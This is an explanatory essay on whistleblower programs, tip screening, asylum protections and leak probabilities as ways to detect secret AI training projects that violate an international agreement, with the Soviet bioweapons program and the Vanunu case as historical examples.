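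Investigators also have to avoid exposing the whistleblower. If only four people could open the allocation spreadsheet, the company would know from a demand for that file that one of them had talked. Investigators can hide the source by requesting the same records from several developers, or by asking for every allocation over a year. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests a similar precaution for interviews. Inspectors would see every employee for the same length of time, so that a longer meeting would not reveal who had something to report. The paper acknowledges that this would be impractical at companies such as TSMC or Amazon's cloud business, which each have around 100,000 employees, but it could work for a research team of fifty.

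Baker and colleagues also want to ensure that employees know enough to recognize a violation. One way would be to give every approved training run a permit number and require developers to put it in the job log and on the invoice. A technician who saw 5,000 chips running for weeks under a job with no number would not have to work out what they were computing to recognize a violation. The authority could check a suspicious number against its register. A violator could copy a number from a legal run, but then two sites would be using the same one.

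### One thousand tips

Suppose the office receives 1,000 tips in a year and five of them describe real violations. For comparison, the SEC received about 24,980 tips in fiscal 2024 and rewarded 47 people, or roughly two per thousand tips. The office's staff check every tip for obvious errors. This first screen passes 90 percent of the true tips and 5 percent of the false ones.

True tips that pass: 5 × 0.90 = 4.5

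False tips that pass: 995 × 0.05 = 49.75

About 54 tips pass the first screen, and only 8 percent of them are true. Most are false because there were 199 false tips for every true one before screening. If inspectors raided every site named in the remaining tips, they would search about eleven innocent companies for each guilty one. Companies would soon complain to Congress, and judges would probably stop approving warrants based on tips that had passed only the first screen.

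The quiet checks of outside records can serve as a second screen. If they are as accurate as the first screen and the two screens' errors are unrelated, about 4 true tips and 2.5 false ones remain, so 62 percent of the remaining tips are true. Inspectors can reasonably visit six or seven sites. However, the two screens together reject almost one true tip in five. That is a serious loss when the limit is meant to prevent a disaster, so the office should keep rejected tips on file and reopen them if a second informant describes the same site.

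The second screen helps only if it uses different evidence, because a forged log that fooled the first reader will probably fool the second. Meter readings and sellers' delivery records are useful here because they come from people who have no reason to support the forgery.

Improving the first screen would also help, mainly if it rejected more false tips. Cutting the share of false tips it passes from 5 percent to 1 percent would raise the proportion of true tips among those that pass from 8 to 31 percent. Passing every true tip, with no change in the share of false ones passed, would raise that proportion only to 9 percent.

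### Staffing and machine-written tips

The SEC's staff for sorting tips has grown more slowly than the number of tips. Beri and Baker cite Platt's figure of 30 to 50 employees for this work. The SEC received roughly 25,000 tips in fiscal 2024, so each employee would have had between 500 and 830 to sort, or at least two every working day.

An AI office would receive fewer tips, but examining each one would take rarer skills. If two specialists spent two weeks on each of the 54 tips that pass the first screen, the work would take about 216 person-weeks a year, enough for five full-time specialists. A government could hire five people who can read a training log, although it would compete with companies that pay several times as much. Acting quickly enough would be harder. The chip-export bill allows 60 days for a first decision, which is far too long for a run that crosses the legal cap on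 its 24th day. The office would need someone on duty who could examine an urgent tip within a day or two and, if it looked sound, ask a court for an order to preserve records.

AI may also increase the number of false tips. In *AI and the SEC Whistleblower Program* (Schneier on Security, 2024), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders point out that sending the SEC a weak complaint takes almost no effort, while the SEC has to spend time reading it. They expected AI to make complaints even easier to write. They also describe ways companies could exploit this, such as filing complaints against competitors in bulk, or sending the agency so many minor but accurate tips about the whole industry that it never reaches their own violations. AI developers would be unusually good at this because they own the best tools for it.

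If the example had ten times as many false tips but still only five true ones, about 500 tips would pass the first screen and fewer than 1 percent of those would be true. The office would need 44 specialists instead of five, even if the machine-written tips were no more convincing than the rest. An AI system given thousands of real training logs can write a plausible fake, so the share of false tips that pass might rise too.

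Schneier and Sanders acknowledge that AI will help the SEC's staff sort tips faster and might help ordinary people file them. They still conclude that rule changes cannot fix a program in which private informants and the government have different interests, and they would prefer properly staffed agencies. Their argument is stronger for securities than for AI training. Much of the evidence in securities cases is public, and an analyst with no inside knowledge can file a tip, but even an agency with unlimited staff would have trouble finding a cluster that nobody had told it about.

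The chip-export bill's rules against frivolous tips would help only a little. BIS could bar a named person who kept sending bad tips, but an anonymous sender could return under a new identity. The perjury rule deters people who want a reward, but a company trying to waste the office's time would not claim one. A filing fee would discourage people who send tips in bulk, though an anonymous insider would need an untraceable way to pay it.

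A better filter would be to ask for details that an insider could easily supply but others would struggle to guess, such as the serial number of a server, the name of a job in the cloud company's system, or the date and size of a delivery. A program could compare these details with the authority's register within seconds and send the matches to a specialist. Tips without them would go to the back of the queue, but the office should not discard them, because a cleaner or an electrician may have seen something important and know none of these details.

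The office should not reject a tip merely because a chatbot seems to have written it. A foreign engineer may use one to translate her report, and an engineer who fears her manager would recognize her writing has good reason to use one to reword it.

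## Secret projects run by states or by very small teams

Even a reporting office with good filters and enough specialists is part of a government. If that government runs the prohibited project, the officials who read the tip, the inspectors who would visit the site and the judges who would hear a retaliation claim are all part of the state that is violating the limits.

Suppose a defense ministry trains an illegally large model at a military base, with the approval of the head of government. If a technician reports it to the national AI authority, the authority probably cannot act on the tip, because the ministry can refuse to let inspectors onto the base. A fine would only move money from one public account to another, so a reward based on a share of the fine makes little sense. The ministry can also classify the project, which may make the technician's report a crime.

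In some countries, domestic law could still help stop a secret state project. If a ministry has hidden the project from the legislature or the country's leader, a report to either could end it, and independent courts might protect the person who made the report. But domestic law offers little help once the country's leaders have approved the violation.

Scher and colleagues point out that the international inspection system for nuclear materials has channels for reporting, but that neither the system nor the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty behind it would protect an informant from retaliation by their own government.

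### What Article X would protect

Article X of their draft agreement tries to supply that protection. It covers anyone who in good faith gives the coalition or a member state credible information about an actual, attempted or planned violation. Reports can concern concealed chips, undeclared data centers, prohibited research, false declarations, or other activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction. The whistleblower can be a public official, employee, contractor, supplier or researcher. The protection extends to family members and close associates who help the whistleblower or whom the report puts at risk.

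Member states would have to prevent dismissal and blacklisting, as well as reprisals that usually only a state can carry out, such as prosecution, imprisonment, visa cancellation and restrictions on movement. Secrecy contracts would be void where they limited protected reports. Mistreating a whistleblower would itself violate the agreement. The Executive Council, which governs the coalition, could respond by demanding more monitoring, making the offending state give up AI hardware or calling for sanctions.

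An engineer in prison could not invoke any of these protections herself. Another government would have to take up her case and argue that she was imprisoned for reporting the project, even if the official charge was tax fraud.

The coalition's technical body would run a secure channel for anonymous reports, and each member state would run a national channel connected to it. An informant who suspects her own government should use the international channel, but her government may still see the report. Under the draft, the United States and China each run an independent verification effort, and the technical body must give both countries all the information it receives, unfiltered. If a Chinese engineer reported a secret Chinese cluster, Beijing would apparently get the report. The draft instructs the technical body to protect her identity, but a description of a hidden cluster may point to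 the handful of people who have seen it. An exception for tips about the receiving country would fix this.

She could instead go directly to another government, because Article X also protects people who give information to a member state. Read literally, it would protect an American engineer who told the Chinese government about a secret American training run. American prosecutors would probably treat that as espionage today, and the clause would be hard to get through the Senate.

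### From a tip to a challenge inspection

Credible information, including a whistleblower's, can lead to a challenge inspection of a suspected site. Once the Executive Council calls for one, the host country has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. In the meantime, officials from another member state may search people and vehicles leaving the site. Nobody could move ten thousand chips past those searches unnoticed in a day, but the site's staff would have time to erase logs or send a finished model elsewhere over a network.

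The Council must approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. On a plain reading, either could block an inspection of its own territory. That would leave the whistleblower clause weakest against the two countries most able to run a secret project.

A state could refuse an inspection, as North Korea did when the International Atomic Energy Agency received intelligence about the country's undeclared plutonium production and demanded a special inspection. The other country could treat the refusal as further evidence, and the draft lets members take "Protective Actions" against a state that is trying to build superintelligence, from sabotage by hackers to, as a last resort, military strikes. A false tip could therefore do far more damage than a wasted investigation, so the technical body would need independent evidence before anyone acted on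 one person's word.

The draft also caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in any one country, unless the Council agrees on another number. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) gives a similar figure, 18 a year, for American and Russian inspections of each other's nuclear facilities between 2011 and 2022.

### Asylum and payment

Article X requires member states to offer asylum or humanitarian protection to whistleblowers and their families, with travel documents and secure transit. Protecting families matters because a government can punish relatives who stay behind. Scher and colleagues suggest the 1951 Refugee Convention as a legal basis, though it may need an amendment to make clear that reporting an AI project can qualify someone as a refugee. They also cite two American precedents. A 1949 law lets the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate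 families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union.

In the earlier inequality, asylum lowers r, the chance that retaliation succeeds. Suppose the engineer faces prison, which raises her loss from $4 million to the equivalent of $40 million. With the other figures unchanged and no legal protection, she would need a reward of more than $235 million. If asylum cut the chance of retaliation from 60 percent to 5 percent, $15 million would be enough. No plausible reward makes up for a likely prison sentence, so an agreement should put getting people out safely ahead of paying them.

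Article X provides for whistleblower "incentives" but does not mention money. In their notes on another article, Scher and colleagues say states could offer whistleblowers financial incentives, but in the notes on Article X they warn that this "may be seen as paying citizens to defect on their own countries." The worry seems justified, because each government would be helping to pay its own officials to inform its main rival, and could present any official it caught as a mercenary. A less provocative option would be to guarantee housing, a salary and a research job in the new country, which would replace what the whistleblower gave up without looking like payment for secrets.

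### Reaching people whom the state is watching

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, notes that standard tools for private communication, such as the anonymizing network Tor, don't help an informant who works under video surveillance or whose computer the state has already compromised. It proposes that the inspecting side secure a building near the developer's offices and that the agreement oblige the developer to send all relevant employees there regularly, so that a visit wouldn't identify anyone as an informant.

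An employee could check whether her government's declarations match what she knows. The developer would load the relevant ones, such as training code or the allocation of chips between projects, onto a personal computer. She would read them while representatives of both sides watched her from where they couldn't see the screen, so the inspectors would learn nothing confidential from the files and her own side wouldn't know what she looked at. The inspectors could take a cryptographic fingerprint of the files to confirm that the developer had shown her the same declarations it gave to inspectors elsewhere. An engineer who knew that a project had used 5,000 chips throughout March could then report that the declaration left it out.

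This is considerably better than the interviews in the draft agreement. The researcher's home state may oversee those interviews to prevent misconduct, and few people will accuse their government in front of one of its officials.

A state would not send staff to the building from a project that it denies having. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could use publications and social media to work out who should be on the list, and could test whether the people who turn up know what their supposed jobs require. Impostors might also confess. These checks could expose a secret project that borrows researchers from a declared one, but would do little to expose a team that a state had trained and kept separate from the start.

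Baker and colleagues doubt that even good incentives would overcome a major state effort to divide up knowledge and secure loyalty. Scher ranks whistleblowers first against covert projects and concludes that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective ways to find such projects. In an earlier report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart also expected whistleblower programs to be effective.

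Scher disagrees with Baker and colleagues less than it seems. Scher compares whistleblowers with the alternatives, and a cheap method that may fail can still be the best available. Baker and colleagues ask whether a state could rely on whistleblowers alone to verify a rival's compliance, which is a much higher standard. Scher also calls secret data centers the hardest problem of all, so his ranking doesn't mean he is confident that whistleblowers would work.

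### How many insiders it takes

The usual argument for optimism is that large secrets leak. Suppose each of n insiders has the same chance q of reporting in a given year, and each decides independently. One insider stays silent with probability 1 − q, and all of them do so with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance of at least one report is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^n

With q at 1 percent, the result depends heavily on the size of the project. The table's third column shortens the period to two months, about as long as a large training run might take. The last column uses a much lower reporting rate, based on real secrets.

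| Insiders | One year, q = 1% | Two months, same rate | One year, q = 0.0245% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 39% | 8% | 1% |
| 500 | 99% | 57% | 12% |

At the 1 percent rate, an insider would almost certainly report a 500-person project within a year, but the project would have a fair chance of finishing a two-month run first.

The 1 percent figure is an assumption, and probably too high, since it is 40 times the highest leak rate estimated in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016). That paper used a similar model to test claims such as a faked moon landing, and estimated leak rates from three secrets that came out: mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Tuskegee syphilis experiment, and faulty forensic work at the FBI. Its estimates range from about 4 in a million per person per year to 2.45 in 10,000, the rate in the last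 column.

Grimes deliberately kept his estimates low by counting everyone who might have known, including all 30,000 NSA staff, though far fewer probably did. If 1,000 people knew about the surveillance program, his method would give a rate about 30 times higher. However, his sample consists of secrets that leaked, which biases his estimates upward.

Members of an agreement would also have to decide whether a lack of reports is evidence that no secret project exists. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* describes the philosopher Charles Pigden's idea that a conspiracy is "defectible" if its members would lose little and gain a lot by leaving. The absence of defectors counts as evidence against a conspiracy only if the conspiracy would be defectible. Suppose one government thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its rival has a secret project with 500 insiders, and a year passes without a report.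 If such a project had a 99 percent chance of producing a report in that time, the government's estimate should fall to about 0.1 percent. If the chance was only 12 percent, the estimate should fall only to about 9 percent. Safe channels and asylum would make a report of a real project more likely, so they could reassure rivals even if nobody ever used them.

### When insiders are not independent

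The formula assumes that insiders decide independently, but they work under the same guards and have often heard the same arguments for the project. Suppose half of all secret projects have perfectly loyal staff, while in the other half each insider has a 2 percent chance of reporting. The average is still 1 percent, but the chance of a report from a project with 500 insiders falls from 99 percent to 50 percent, because the loyal half will never produce one. With ten insiders, the chance hardly changes. Shared loyalty therefore lowers the chance of a report most in large projects, where the formula makes a report look most likely.

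States also choose whom to admit to a secret project. If screening cut the average insider's chance of reporting from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, 500 screened insiders would be about as likely to produce a report as 50 unscreened ones. A country with many engineers could probably screen that well, particularly if it recruited people who thought a rival was also cheating.

Some people on the project won't know that the work is illegal. If only one in ten of the 500 understands what the project is for, n is 50. A government has better ways to keep its staff from knowing this than a company does. It can tell them that the project has an exemption, and nobody inside may be able to check.

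Scher suggests that leaders could publicly declare secret AI development a serious offense even when a superior orders it. He cites a precedent from 1973, when CIA director James Schlesinger ordered employees to report any activity outside the agency's charter. A leader could easily make such a declaration insincerely, but it would still give staff a reason to doubt later orders to do such work, and perhaps some protection if they refused.

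### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Soviet Union was massively expanding its biological weapons program when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The treaty came into force in 1975. *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and factories, which worked under the cover of the Academy of Sciences, the agriculture and health ministries, and a supposedly civilian drug enterprise called Biopreparat.

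Another account by the Federation of American Scientists cites estimates of more than 40,000 workers, including 9,000 scientists, of whom 1,000 to 2,000 were experts on deadly pathogens. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed a program ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official, defected in 1992 and gave further details.

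So a state broke a treaty for 14 years, with tens of thousands of staff, before a senior insider exposed the scale of the violation. That is very hard to reconcile with a reporting rate of 1 percent per person per year. At that rate, the chance that even 1,000 people who knew would all stay silent for a year is about 1 in 23,000. Applying Grimes's method to 14 years and 1,500 knowledgeable experts gives a rate of roughly 3 in 100,000 per person per year. A secret AI project with 500 such insiders would then have less than a 2 percent chance of exposure in a year.

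That calculation may be too pessimistic. Intelligence services could have had earlier informants whose names are still secret, and many of the experts may have known only their own part of the work. The Soviet insiders also had nothing like Article X. The convention set up no inspectorate to receive tips, and reporting to a foreign government meant escaping from a country that restricted travel.

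The program continued for years after 1989, at least into the 1990s under the Russian Federation, even though an excellent source had told two governments about this grave violation. Zilinskas, one of the program's historians, notes that Pasechnik's name did not become public until 1994. A training run lasts months, so it could finish before a similar disclosure led a government to stop it.

### Mordechai Vanunu

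Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's nuclear research center near Dimona, secretly photographed the site before leaving his job in 1985. The next year he gave the pictures to *The Sunday Times* in London, which had nuclear weapons experts check his account. Before the story appeared, Israeli agents lured him from Britain to Italy. *40 years later* (Hall, 2026) recounts that they drugged and abducted him on 30 September 1986. An Israeli court sentenced him to 18 years in prison, and he spent 11 of them in solitary confinement. He was released in 2004, but Israel still forbids him to leave the country or speak to foreigners.

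Vanunu was already abroad when the agents reached him, so a right to asylum alone might not have protected him. He would also have needed guards, a hiding place, and probably someone to tell him not to travel. Article X provides for secure transit but contains less about the years afterwards, when a state may still want to punish the whistleblower to deter others.

Vanunu also had no treaty violation to report, because Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The AI draft would protect people who report activities that risk human extinction even if their country hasn't signed, and member states could give asylum to an informant from outside the coalition. But a non-member would have made no promise not to punish the informant, and some governments would probably treat one as Israel treated Vanunu.

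Mordechai Vanunu, who revealed Israel's nuclear weapons program, was a technician, and his evidence was good. That is mildly encouraging for AI, because the people who install the chips may be easier to win over than the researchers. But his disclosure did not make Israel give up its weapons or even admit to having them.

We know about these two insiders because they talked, so we can't tell from their cases how often insiders report secret state projects, or how many of their colleagues would have used a safe channel if one had existed. Two cases are also too few to separate the effect of a country's politics from that of one person's character.

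### Small clusters and small teams

States used thousands of people to make biological and nuclear weapons. Developing AI may require far fewer, especially at the low caps that advocates of a ban propose. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how methods of detecting a hidden data center become less effective as the data center shrinks. The table combines the paper's findings with the time each cluster would need to exceed the draft agreement's cap if it ran at half speed.

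| H100s in the cluster | Time to pass the cap | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Just over 2 days | Large cooling plant, unusual for a building of that size |
| 1,000 | 24 days | Cooling units like those on a hotel or hospital |
| 100 | About 8 months | Little: the cluster fits in a 12-meter container |

Satellites can reliably find the largest data centers if nobody is hiding them. This conclusion rests on a study of satellite images in which a computer program found every data center above 10 megawatts (about 10,000 H100s) and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a state could hide a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They estimate that about a million AI chips have no traceable owner, enough for a thousand clusters of about 1,000 chips each.

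Whistleblowers have been proposed as a complement to satellites and power meters. But a small site has fewer employees who could report it, as well as a smaller cooling plant. If each member of a team of five had a 1 percent chance of reporting in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be about 5 percent in one year and 22 percent over five years. It would be lower still if the members were friends with a shared conviction.

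A small team could try to avoid using a large site by spreading training over several locations. This would require more landlords, electricians and suppliers, though each would know less. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* recommends combining whistleblowers with chip tracking and financial investigation of suspicious purchases. It concludes that none of these tools alone could defeat a determined state.

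Scher expects independent researchers to make slow progress unless they find an entirely new approach. As mentioned earlier, Peter Barnett found that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed less computing capacity than eight H100s, but that applies only to developing an idea. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most valuable only show their benefit at scale. A team of five with a promising method would eventually want thousands of chips. If it rented them from a monitored data center, inspectors reviewing the training code could notice the undeclared method. If it looked for unmonitored data centers, it would have to deal with strangers who could report it.

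Scher proposes sting operations in which investigators pose as recruiters for a secret project, or as customers who want chips for one. A chip owner who feared a sting might turn away a real team, and a researcher might refuse a real offer to join. Stings would not stop a team that already has all the members it needs and owns its hardware. Some independent researchers may reveal themselves by publishing their results out of conviction, but by then other people can copy the method.

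### When AI does the research

Governments may at least be able to keep track of human experts. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at around 5,000, and believe the number critical to progress is probably in the hundreds. David Luan, who then led an Amazon AI laboratory, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget. Inspectors could interview 5,000 people regularly, and could ask questions if a dozen of the best changed jobs and became hard to find. The draft agreement provides for both. Its model for following the experts' careers is a center founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work.

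*Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3, and Google DeepMind 1,254 to Gemini. These lists probably leave out many of the people who built and maintained the data centers, so the number of potential witnesses was higher.

Automation threatens both kinds of evidence, experts who go missing and colleagues who talk. Scher writes that most AI research has needed human experts as well as computing power, but that once AI systems are good enough at research, a secret project will need only the computing power. If each insider has a 1 percent chance of reporting in a given year, cutting a project from 500 insiders to 20 would lower the chance of a report that year from 99 percent to 18 percent. Restoring the 99 percent chance would require each of the 20 to have a 22 percent chance of reporting. No reward or asylum scheme's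 record justifies assuming a rate that high, and a state can vet 20 people far more thoroughly than 500.

Records might make up for part of the loss. AI agents usually work from written instructions and produce code, messages and experiment logs, whereas a human researcher can keep an idea in her head. One administrator with access to those files could document an entire project, which few engineers at Biopreparat could have done. But someone still has to get the files out, and a state that controls the machines can delete the files or stop keeping them. Scher suggests using automated classifiers on monitored chips to look for forbidden research in what AI systems read and write. Running a finished model takes relatively few chips, however, so inspectors would need to monitor nearly every cluster to be confident that no such research was going on.

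Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of training AI systems that work as engineers to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. They acknowledge that a state could remove this behavior or never train it in, but doing so would involve people who might themselves talk. An AI system on an isolated military network could also report only to the project's staff. A government accused on the basis of an AI system's report could say that the system had made a mistake or that a rival had tampered with it, so investigators would need physical evidence in any case.

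Such a project would still need people to order it, build the site, connect the power and replace broken chips. Under the draft agreement, a technician who saw more than 16 H100s outside a monitored facility would have a violation to report even if no researcher had ever worked there. An agreement meant to cover automated projects should therefore offer training, secure channels and asylum to technicians and suppliers as much as to scientists.
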